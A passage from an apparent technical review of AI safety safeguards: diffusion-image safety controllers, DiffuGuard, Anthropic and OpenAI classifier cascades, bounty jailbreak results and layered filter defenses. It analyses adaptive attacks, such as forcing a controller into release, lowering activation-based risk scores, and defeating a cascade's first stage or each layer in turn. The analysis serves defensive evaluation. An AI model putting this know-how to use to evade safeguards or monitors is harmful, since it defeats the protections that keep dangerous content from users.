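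SafeCtrl avoids this blind spot by making a new risk map at every step. It compares features of the picture with learned markers for unsafe concepts, then averages the new map with the old one, weighting the new one at 70%. In high-risk regions, it replaces the prompt's normal influence with a version trained to produce safe images. In its designers' tests on I2P, an existing collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, SafeCtrl reduced the number of times a nudity detector fired from 586 without protection to 55, the lowest count among the methods they compared.

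SafeGuider gives each prompt a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the image model. For the rest, a search removes words until the score reaches 0.8, while keeping the meaning reasonably close to the original, so the user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal. Because SafeGuider acts before generation starts, it provides no further protection once a prompt passes.

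How these controllers compare depends heavily on the prompts. On Ring-A-Bell, another set of adversarial prompts, SP-Guard let through fewer unsafe images than Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting (25.5% versus 33.8%), but on MMA-Diffusion it let through more (48.6% versus 41.9%).

How well these controllers work also depends on the image model. SAFREE's designers report that it cut unsafe images by 48% and 47% on two newer versions of Stable Diffusion. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests SAFREE on two other models, using ten images per prompt and measuring the share of prompts that gave at least one unsafe image. SAFREE lowered that share from 77.8% to 67.0% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but raised it from 54.0% to 61.3% on FLUX.1 Dev. Xue and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to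 adapt SAFREE to both models, so a better adaptation might have avoided the increase. Still, the result suggests that steering does not always make a model safer.

SafeDIG ranks the places in the network where a correction could act, and the types of correction, before anyone uses the system, whereas *Decoupled Safety Control* leaves that choice until generation. A user's prompt therefore cannot change SafeDIG's choice, although the correction still depends on activations that the prompt helps to produce. On FLUX.1 Dev, SafeDIG lowered the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image to 38.0%.

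### One step of *Decoupled Safety Control*

*Decoupled Safety Control* makes more decisions during generation than any of these. It works on top of an older safeguard, either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. The SAFREE version works as follows.

The controller draws its evidence from three noise predictions for the current picture: one with the user's prompt, one with SAFREE's filtered prompt and one with no prompt. Subtracting the second from the first gives *d*⁻, the effect of whatever SAFREE filtered out, which the controller uses as evidence of unsafe content. Subtracting the third from the second gives *d*⁺, the effect of the harmless rest of the prompt.

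**Route scores.** The controller has three routes. It can suppress the unsafe content directly, apply a balanced correction that spares harmless content, or release control to SAFREE. Each of the first two routes has a direction *g* in which it would correct the picture and a direction *h* that represents the content to preserve. The controller compares directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It then calculates four scores:

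- **Unsafe pressure**, *π* = ½ × (1 + cos(*g*, *d*⁻)), is high when the correction lines up with the unsafe evidence.
- **Preservation demand**, *κ* = ½ × (1 + cos(*h*, *d*⁺)), is high when the content to preserve lines up with the evidence of harmless content.
- **Entanglement**, *η* = max(0, cos(*g*, *h*)), is high when the correction overlaps with the content to preserve.
- **Support**, *ω*, is the average of a map, with values from 0 to 1, of where the correction would apply. If a route has no map, its support is 1.

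A route is admissible only if *κ* is at least 0.80, *η* is at most 0.56 and *ω* is at least 0.08. The designers set these thresholds on separate calibration data and used the same values for every benchmark.

**Choice of route.** Among the routes that qualify, the controller picks the one with the highest unsafe pressure. If neither qualifies, it releases control.

**Correction.** The chosen route produces a correction *ũ*. For suppression, this is the direction *g*, limited to the area on the map. The balanced route starts from the same kind of correction and subtracts some or all of its overlap with *h*, depending on how high the entanglement is. For release, *ũ* is zero. The controller then adds

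*u* = (1 − *ρ*) × *α* × *ũ*

to SAFREE's own step. The strength *α* stays between 0.94 and 1.22. The release coefficient *ρ* is zero for the first 72% of the steps and then rises to at most 0.85. In a run of fifty steps, the added correction therefore starts to fade after step 36, and from step 48 only 15% of it remains. If the controller has chosen release, *ρ* is 1 at any step.

### A worked example of release

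The scores below are invented, but the thresholds are those in the paper. Both pictures are at step 20 of 50.

| Picture | Route | *π* | *κ* (at least 0.80) | *η* (at most 0.56) | *ω* (at least 0.08) | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Suppress | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.20 | Yes |
| First | Balance | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Second | Suppress | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.20 | No |
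| Second | Balance | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.20 | No |

For the first picture, both routes qualify, and the controller selects suppression because 0.82 is higher than 0.74. At step 20, *ρ* is still zero. If *α* is 1.1, the controller adds 1.1 × *ũ* to SAFREE's step.

The second picture has higher unsafe pressure on both routes, so the evidence for a correction is stronger. But its harmful and harmless content overlap more, and entanglement is above 0.56 on both routes, so neither route qualifies. *ũ* is therefore 0, *ρ* is 1 and the correction is (1 − 1) × *α* × 0 = 0. The controller leaves SAFREE's own step unchanged.

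The designers deliberately made the controller release its correction when the overlap with harmless content is heavy, because the correction could ruin the picture. But they built the controller for pictures that mix harmful and harmless content, where this overlap can occur. The balanced route handles moderate overlap, and above the threshold only the older safeguard remains.

An attacker might try to push a picture past that threshold with a prompt that ties the unsafe content closely to something harmless. Low support would have the same effect, so an unsafe element that occupies only a small part of the picture might also lead to release. These are inferences from the equations, and the paper does not test whether an attacker can cause release.

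The attack may be hard because the controller makes a new decision at every step. A single release therefore achieves little, and the attacker would have to keep entanglement high for much of the run. The prompt would also have to get past SAFREE, which is still running. However, an attacker who knows the equations can calculate all four scores for any prompt, and the thresholds are fixed. When the designers ran the controller on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, it added a correction in most of its decisions and seldom left SAFREE to act alone. But nobody had written those prompts to raise entanglement, so the low release rate is weak evidence of how the controller would handle prompts written for that purpose.

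### Results on prompts written for other targets

The designers tested the controller on an older version of Stable Diffusion with 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts. They counted an attack as successful if NudeNet, an automated nudity detector, scored the image above 0.6.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No protection | 96.2% |
| SAFREE alone | 60.1% |
| SAFREE with the full controller | 16.7% |
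| Evidence stage replaced | 39.4% |
| Scoring stage replaced | 41.9% |
| Choice of route replaced | 45.2% |
| Construction of the correction replaced | 46.2% |
| Strength and timing replaced | 49.2% |

In each of the last five rows, the designers replaced only one stage of the controller with SAFREE's default behavior. The full controller lowered attack success by 43.4 percentage points, and replacing any single stage lost between 52% and 75% of that improvement. Replacing the scheduler, which sets strength and timing, caused the largest loss.

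These figures are good evidence that the controller works on these prompts. The 16.7% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 14.5% to 19.0%, far below SAFREE's rate. The result also holds when people judge the images instead of a detector. Five doctoral students, who did not know which method had produced each image, judged 13.1% unsafe with the controller and 47.9% unsafe with a rival addition to SAFREE. The controller also lowered attack success from 88.1% to 16.9% when added to Safe Latent Diffusion, so the benefit is not specific to SAFREE.

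But the prompts come from static sets that other researchers had released earlier, so the 16.7% measures how often attacks designed for other targets also work on this controller. The paper acknowledges that its tests do not fully capture deployment and that people may still find ways around such mechanisms. The figures for the replaced stages show how much protection depends on each stage, but they don't measure attacks designed for this controller either, because an attacker who misled a stage would not necessarily make it behave like SAFREE's default.

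*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes another safeguard that intervenes during denoising, and reports that it reduced harmful images from five families of existing attacks. Testing on several families lowers the chance that a defense works against only one style of prompt, but it does not show what an attacker could achieve by studying the new defense.

The 60.1% success rate is not necessarily the worst case for *Decoupled Safety Control*, even if a fooled controller leaves SAFREE active. One reason the return-to-baseline objection fails here is that 60.1% is also a static result. MMA-Diffusion is older than SAFREE, so its prompts were not optimized against SAFREE, and an attacker who did optimize against it could succeed more often. The same prompts succeed 96.2% of the time with no protection, so a stronger attack has plenty of room to exceed 60.1%.

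The second reason is that a misled controller might do harm rather than merely fail to help. Release leaves SAFREE's step unchanged, but the other two routes alter the picture, and an attacker might be able to influence how it changes. Yu and Moon found that strong guidance produced new pictures that were equally unsafe, and Xue and colleagues found that SAFREE raised the share of unsafe prompts on one model. Neither result involved an attack on the controller or this particular method, so they show only that such harm is plausible. An adaptive test would have to measure the whole system rather than assume that SAFREE's published rate is the limit.

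### Designers who attacked their own risk scores

At least two groups have tried to fool the estimators in their own defenses. Qi and colleagues attacked their defense, SafeGuider, assuming an attacker who knows everything about both the image model and the defense. Like Zhan and colleagues, they used a joint attack, with one weight on producing an unsafe image and another on getting past SafeGuider's recognizer, the classifier that scores the prompt. They counted a success only if the prompt passed the recognizer and produced an unsafe image.

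The original prompts succeeded 87.2% of the time without SafeGuider and 0.46% of the time with it. The joint attack succeeded most often, 1.84% of the time, when its two goals had equal weight. With all the weight on fooling the recognizer, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.3% of those produced an unsafe image. Qi and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, because a prompt has to lose its harmful meaning to look safe.

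However, the 7.34% also suggests that the search was weak. Passing the recognizer is easy if the attack has no other goal, because almost any ordinary harmless prompt will do. The recognizer wrongly flagged only 0.15% of captions from a standard photo collection. An optimizer that fails at this task more than 90% of the time is probably not finding the best available prompts, unless its setup kept it close to the harmful originals. A better search method could therefore raise the 1.84% success rate.

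### DiffuGuard

The other case comes from text. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and turns the rest back into blanks. It repeats this until the answer is complete. *DIFFUGUARD* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that tokens fixed in the early steps have a decisive influence on whether the answer is safe, because the model normally doesn't revise them.

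The defense has two parts. The first adds randomness to the choice of which tokens to keep, so that a confident but harmful prediction is not always kept. The randomness is strongest at the first step and falls steadily to zero at the last. This schedule depends only on the step number, so an attacker cannot change it through the prompt.

The second part is a controller with a risk score and a gate. It assumes that a jailbreak consists of a harmful request and a template wrapped around it. Before generation, the software runs the request alone through the model and averages the resulting activations into a list of numbers, *h*(request). It does the same for the complete prompt to get *h*(prompt). The risk score, which Li and colleagues call Safety Divergence, is

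*D* = 1 − cos(*h*(request), *h*(prompt)).

A high score means the template has greatly changed how the model represents the request. If *D* reaches 0.1, the software blanks out 90% of the first block of the answer and has the model fill it in again, without letting it reuse the same tokens in the same places. This design requires the software to identify which part of a prompt is the request, but in real use the attacker writes both the template and the request and has no reason to mark where one ends.

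Protection also depends strongly on the gate. Li and colleagues varied its threshold on LLaDA, one of the four models they studied, using PAD, an existing jailbreak method for diffusion language models. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the attack success rate from 59.6% to 88.5%. Prompts that lower the risk score should have a similar effect, since they also make the repair less likely to start.

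Li and colleagues then tried three adaptive attacks, all based on PAD:

- **Repeated sampling** generated five answers to each prompt with different amounts of randomness, and counted a success if any of them was harmful. It was not aimed at the risk score.
- **Gradient search** added text to the prompt that it had optimized to lower the risk score.
- **Threshold probing** used another language model to keep rewriting the prompt, also to lower the risk score.

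The table gives the attack success rates on LLaDA and on Dream, another of the four models.

| Attack | LLaDA, undefended | LLaDA, defended | Dream, undefended | Dream, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD, unmodified | 93.7% | 24.4% | 99.2% | 37.3% |
| Repeated sampling | 98.9% | 36.0% | 100% | 40.4% |
| Gradient search | 88.3% | 44.4% | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Threshold probing | 98.8% | 65.6% | 98.3% | 84.6% |

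Unmodified PAD's success rates against the defense match those the paper reports elsewhere for DiffuGuard combined with a safety instruction in the system prompt, so the adaptive tests probably included that instruction too. With DiffuGuard alone, unmodified PAD succeeded 59.6% of the time on LLaDA and 31.2% on Dream.

Threshold probing more than doubled the attack success rate on both models, and on Dream it left the defended model's rate only about 14 percentage points below the undefended model's. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the defense remains robust under adaptive attack is therefore too generous. The automated judge used to score the answers labeled somewhat more of them harmful than people did. In a check of 200 answers to unmodified PAD on the defended Dream model, people counted 30.5% as harmful, compared with the judge's 37.3% on the full set. An error of that size would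 not change this assessment.

The results on undefended models also help show whether fooling an estimator weakens the attack. The attack on TRAIL by Dai and colleagues had suggested that estimators that read activations might be harder to fool without making the answers worse. DiffuGuard's score also comes from activations, yet fooling it did little to reduce the attack's success. Compared with unmodified PAD, gradient search lowered success on the undefended models by 5.4 percentage points on LLaDA and 3.3 on Dream. Threshold probing raised it on LLaDA and lowered it by only one point on Dream. The judge recorded only whether an answer was harmful, so some loss of usefulness could have gone unnoticed.

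Both attacks on the risk score need feedback about it, which a public service would not normally give, so they are stronger than what many real attackers could do. In other respects they are weaker than they could be. The attacks optimized only the risk score and relied on PAD to supply the harmful answer. Li and colleagues did not test an attack that pursues both goals at once, or combine threshold probing with repeated sampling, which an attacker could easily do. They tried the adaptive attacks on two of their four models and with only one of the two jailbreak methods designed for diffusion language models. The 65.6% and 84.6% are therefore not upper limits, but they are much more informative than the 24.4% and 37.3% that a test with unmodified PAD would have given. Later work, including Singh's *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026), has found further weaknesses in the denoising process of diffusion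 language models.

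## Cascades that decide which requests get a full check

A cascade uses a gate to decide which requests get a second, more accurate check, whereas DiffuGuard uses one to decide which answers to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built text safeguards as cascades, and the main weakness of the design follows from simple arithmetic.

### Either check may block, or both must flag

A designer with two checks can let either one block a request, or block only when both flag it. Suppose the first check flags 95% of attacks and the second flags 98% of the attacks it examines. If either can block, an attack gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are unrelated, that happens 5% × 2% = 0.1% of the time, so the system catches 99.9% of attacks. If both must flag an attack to block it, the system catches 95% × 98% = 93.1%.

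A cascade looks like two layers of protection, but it is a system in which both checks must flag. The second check examines only what the first one passes on, so a request that the first check clears goes through even if the second would have caught it. Therefore

share caught = share the first check flags × share of those that the second check flags,

and the result can never exceed the first factor. If an attacker finds wording that cuts first-stage detection from 95% to 10%, the cascade catches at most 10% of attacks, however good the second stage is.

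| | Either may block | Both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, as designed | 99.9% | 93.1% |
| Attacks caught if the first check flags only 10% | 98.2% | 9.8% |
| Harmless requests blocked, if the first check flags 10% of them and the second 0.5% | 10.5% | 0.05% |

The bottom row shows why designers build cascades anyway. When either check may block a request, false alarms add up, so both checks need strict thresholds, which makes them miss attacks. In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check. The first check can therefore flag far more requests than if every flag meant a refusal, and a well-designed one should start with a detection rate above 95%.

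### What a loose first threshold costs

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first stage sent about 10% of real traffic to the second. To avoid the second stage, an attack had to look less suspicious than the most suspicious tenth of ordinary conversations. If the first stage sent 40%, the attack would have to look even less suspicious, and the changes needed might remove more of the harmful request.

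The main cost is computation. If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *q* of traffic, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂.

In this cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second. With *c*₂ set to 1 and 10% of traffic passed on, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on 30% of traffic instead would raise the average by nearly half, to 0.63.

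A linear probe changes this calculation because *c*₁ is close to zero. The final system sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so its average compute is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. By the same arithmetic, it could send 43% of traffic there and use no more compute than the earlier cascade. A designer who worries about attacks on the first stage could use some of the saved compute to loosen the threshold and send more traffic to the second stage.

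Loosening the threshold for the final decision affects users directly, because more harmless requests are refused. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cybersecurity skills, and accepts that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. A looser first stage also sends more harmless requests to the check that can refuse them, but it cannot cause more refusals than that check would produce if it examined every request.

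A cascade depends on its first stage unless the threshold is set so that every request goes to the full check. Cunningham and colleagues chose their threshold using attacks that people had already written, which give little evidence of how far a new attack could lower the first stage's score.

### From two filters to an exchange classifier

The original Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, checked every exchange with both an input filter and an output filter rather than a cascade. Each filter examined its own part of the exchange, and either could block it, so an attacker had to get past both.

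In further testing, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that could do so. One split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text, and the other had the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only when read with the prompt, which the output filter did not have.

These attacks often made the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This supports the idea that text written to mislead a check can also make the answer worse. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage.

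The successor system, published in January 2026, began with a single exchange classifier. It checked the prompt first, then checked the answer in batches of tokens as the model wrote it, each time together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input filter could do this without special training. The exchange classifier checked all traffic, so there was no step that chose which requests to check and that an attacker could fool, but running it took a lot of compute.

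The two-stage cascade reduced that cost by a factor of 5.4. Much of the saving came from the updated second-stage classifier rather than the gate, since the classifier alone cut the cost to a third. The final system used a probe as its first stage, which raised the total reduction to more than fortyfold. Anthropic estimates that this system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

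### How the probe works

The probe reads activations from every layer of the protected model and produces a score at each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training it presents a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one open with the same innocent sentences, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a score of 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's contribution to the training loss by

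*w*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*/*T*),

where *z*(*t*) is the probe's raw score for harm, averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over all scored positions, and *T* sets how strongly the weights favor high scores. Tokens that look harmless to the probe then count for almost nothing, so it can give an innocent opening a low score without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. The averaging keeps one stray high score from making a whole exchange look harmful.

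When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and bases its final decision on both scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

The probe therefore affects the outcome twice, once at the gate and once in the final decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system escalates an exchange when the probe's score is above −4 and blocks it when the final score is above 0. An attack that scores 1 on the probe and 3 on the classifier has a final score of 1.90, so the system blocks it. If new wording lowers the probe's score to −3 without changing the classifier's score, the system still escalates the exchange, but the final score falls to −0.30 and the attack succeeds.

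Combining the scores also helps because an attacker who fools only the classifier still has to overcome the probe's share of the score. On a fixed set of attacks, the combined score missed fewer than either component alone. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights on the same attacks they used for this comparison, which may slightly overstate the benefit, but equal weights did nearly as well.

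### What the paid attackers found

The tests of all four systems followed much the same design as the 2025 bounty program. In that program, Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The researchers described the system's architecture to the participants and let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

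For the later tests, Anthropic set eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and raised the maximum reward to between $25,000 and $35,000. Language models graded each answer against a list of details taken from an unprotected model's answers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions that scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's.

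| System | Computing cost (two filters = 100) | Real traffic refused | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

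The first row describes a later version of the 2025 design, not the strict prototype. The refusal rate in the last row comes from the month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic estimates that attackers spent 1,736 hours on that system.

These rates are uncertain because they are based on so few vulnerabilities. At the rate for the two filters, attackers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, so finding only two could easily be luck. The comparison between the two filters and the cascade is more persuasive, because attackers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade and would have found about eleven at the filters' rate. At the cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 in the final system, so finding one is hardly evidence that adding the probe made the defense stronger. Query counts also measure effort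 imperfectly, since a skilled attacker may need far fewer queries.

The tests also differed in other ways. The systems protected different Claude models, and before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, restructured the rewards and gave participants sample questions with their grading lists. Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the later systems' low rates more impressive.

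Attacks that answered all eight questions are the most dangerous. Attackers found four of these against the two filters at the half-detail standard, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty program found one against the final system. For the cascade of two classifiers, the paper reports only that no attack answered all eight in detail similar to an unprotected model's. That standard is harder to meet, so the result does not rule out an attack that answered all eight in half the detail.

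Some attacks may also have been less useful than their scores implied. In the 2025 program, the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording the questions until they were nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that collected points through volume.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This considerably weakens the bounty result for that cascade, which shows only what the program's participants could achieve with several hundred thousand queries. In the conference abstract of an earlier version, for ICLR 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had presented the same cascade as the production system and cited the bounty results as evidence of protection against universal jailbreaks. The paper reports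 no equivalent expert attack on the final system with the probe.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later automated a successful attack on classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, but the attack drew so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, 2026). AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. A cascade could supply some of the data, because its first stage flags many exchanges that the system ends up allowing.

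### Did the tests isolate the first stage?

None of these results measures how well the first stage withstands an attacker who targets it specifically. Bounty participants attacked whole systems. For the six high-risk vulnerabilities in the two cascades, the paper does not report whether the first stage cleared the attack or passed it to a second stage that let it through. This matters for the repair because a better second-stage classifier would not stop attacks that never reach it.

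Whole-system results provide some indirect evidence about the first stage. A cascade cannot catch an attack that its first stage clears, so if it caught 99% of a set of attacks, the first stage must have flagged at least 99% of them. But queries in a bounty program can also fail because the protected model refused or gave an answer too poor to score, without either stage acting. The published counts therefore cannot be used to calculate the first stage's detection rate.

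The exchange classifier and the first cascade had almost the same vulnerability rate, but this doesn't establish whether the gate reduced robustness, because Anthropic changed the classifier at the same time. The exchange classifier was based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and the cascade's second stage on the newer Haiku 4.5, so a better second stage may have made up for attacks that the gate missed. A cleaner comparison would use the same second-stage classifier with and without the gate.

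Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had not used in training. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. A cascade of the probe and the larger classifier did better on these exchanges than the larger classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the compute.

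The gate does not seem to weaken the defense against existing attacks, but this result comes from a static attack set. The final system's bounty program let attackers adapt, but only to the probe and the classifier together.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking its final output, but it cites no test against an attack optimized to fool the probe. The attacks on TRAIL and DiffuGuard did lower scores computed from activations. Those attackers had more information than a Claude user would, and neither target was a probe trained to detect harm, so Anthropic may be right about ordinary attackers, but its claim still needs a direct test.

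The return-to-baseline objection is weak here because the cascade replaced a classifier that examined everything, and the model's refusal training alone did little to stop the attacks that Sharma and colleagues replayed.

Testing each stage separately would not be enough either, because the software that connects them can fail. A programming error caused one apparent universal jailbreak reported during the 2025 program, by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found during later development that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend end-to-end testing.

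### OpenAI's two-tier system

OpenAI's cascade has a different kind of first stage. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, fast classifiers first detect only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which threat category, if any, the content belongs to and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

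A topic classifier works like a very loose threshold. It sends harmless biology questions to the second tier along with dangerous ones, so an attacker has to hide the subject of the request and not just its purpose. The drawback is that the slower model must examine a lot of legitimate scientific and security work.

OpenAI also partly addresses the weakness of the single gate. For Astra and the two larger GPT-5.6 models, the first tier includes both ordinary topic classifiers and classifiers that read activations, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second tier. If an attacker cut one type's detection rate to 10% while the other type still flagged 95% of attacks, at least 95% would reach the second tier. An attack that fools both types would remove this advantage. The smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, has no activation classifiers.

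OpenAI tested the complete cascade for GPT-5.6 on deliberately difficult examples and reports that it caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. The first tier must have flagged at least those shares. The figures do not show which tier missed the rest, and they come from a static test set.

Adaptive testing gave a less favorable result. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its pre-launch tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's skills intact. The testers had more information than real attackers would, including the second-tier model's reasoning. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix these attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

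OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks shows how much strengthening the safeguards can change a result. Under the best universal jailbreak it found, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks when the safeguards did not block anything, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With blocking on, it completed 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it completed none, though that result applies only to this attack.

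For Astra, OpenAI gave four private testing organizations feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards. A tester can use this feedback to work on the first tier separately and see when an attack gets past it. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although OpenAI's own searches found some that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them. OpenAI reports these results for the whole system and gives no detection rate for the first tier under attack.

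## Whether several layers protect more than one

A cascade blocks an attack only if both of its checks flag it, but when each layer can block a request by itself, an attack has to get past every layer. If two such layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. Independence means that the attacks one layer misses are no harder for the other layer to catch than other attacks.

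Dung and Mai (2026) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, comparing one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, which is worse than the single technique. The paper is about methods of training and designing safe AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to filters.

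### Shared hard cases

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. They hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote on each answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, worked out when such versions fail independently. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on the input *x*. Two versions picked at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

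P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = *p*² + Var(*θ*),

where *p* is the average of *θ*, which is the failure rate of a single version, and Var(*θ*) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, versions by teams that never spoke to each other will still fail together more often than *p*² predicts.

Experiments support the theory. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson tested independently written programs and found far more joint failures than would occur if the programs failed independently. Later researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial joint failure. In another study, a majority vote among five AI-written programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

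The formula also describes two safety layers if *θ*(*x*) is the chance that a layer misses attack *x*. The table below uses invented numbers. In every row, each layer alone misses 10% of all attacks, and the two layers' errors are independent within each group of attacks.

| Mix of attacks | Both layers miss, all attacks | Both layers miss, hard attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard (each layer misses 10%) | 1% | 1% |
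| 80% easy (2.5% missed), 20% hard (40% missed) | 3.25% | 16% |
| 90% easy (1% missed), 10% hard (91% missed) | 8.3% | 83% |

In the last row, the second layer stops less than a fifth of the attacks that get past the first. Adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps. Five such layers would still miss 6.2% of all attacks, whereas five independent layers would miss 0.001%.

The right-hand column matters more for security. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is a reasonable model of ordinary use. An attacker looks for the hard cases and keeps using them. Even if a defender showed that two layers fail independently on a test set, the result would apply only to that mix of attacks. The defender needs to know how often both layers fail on the worst inputs an attacker can find with the available time and money.

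Attacks that are hard for one layer to stop may be easier for a layer that works differently. The covariance of the layers' difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be zero or negative. This is the best argument for combining different mechanisms, but designers have to measure whether it holds for their own layers.

### An attack on each layer in turn

In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a layered defense from open components and attacked it. The team came mainly from the safety research organization FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, and published the work at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026.

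The defense consisted of an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and either filter could block. The team tried six classifiers as filters, setting the thresholds for each so that the whole pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. That rate is far too high for most products, so the test favored the defender.

The main test used ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests about weapons. Three standard attacks succeeded on 62% to 100% of these requests when the model had no filters, and on 0% against the best pipeline. That pipeline's filters used Gemma 2, an ordinary language model, with written instructions and a few examples. Two filters are little help if both are weak. Some purpose-built safety classifiers did much worse than Gemma 2, and one pipeline let through every request under one of the standard attacks.

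McKenzie and colleagues then developed an attack against the components in turn, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests. They could not see inside the pipeline, but they could tell which component had blocked each attempt. The 71% comes from the best of four final candidates. The computing cost was about $1,000, not counting earlier experiments to tune the method.

In another test, they developed the attack on a substitute pipeline with different filters and then used it on the original target. It succeeded on 33% of the requests, for about $30 of computing. To save time, they had picked the best candidates by checking them against the target's individual filters. An attacker without that access would have to test candidates on the whole pipeline and might do worse. This version of the attack would also fail against an output filter that checks the answer as the model generates it, as Anthropic's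 filters do.

The layers did weaken the attack. The standard attack that the team built on worked on 99% of the requests when the model had no filters. The team's staged attack got past the filters most of the time, but it was less effective than the standard attack even against the model without filters. The material meant for the filters interfered with the request, so the model's answers were sometimes less helpful or off topic. The team tuned each part of the attack separately, so tuning them together might recover some of the lost effectiveness.

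The team also used the same general approach, with a different attack, to find weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two commercial systems from 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that the resulting answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses. The team sent Opus 4 so many harmful requests that Anthropic would have banned the account if it had not approved the research.

### What a refusal gives away

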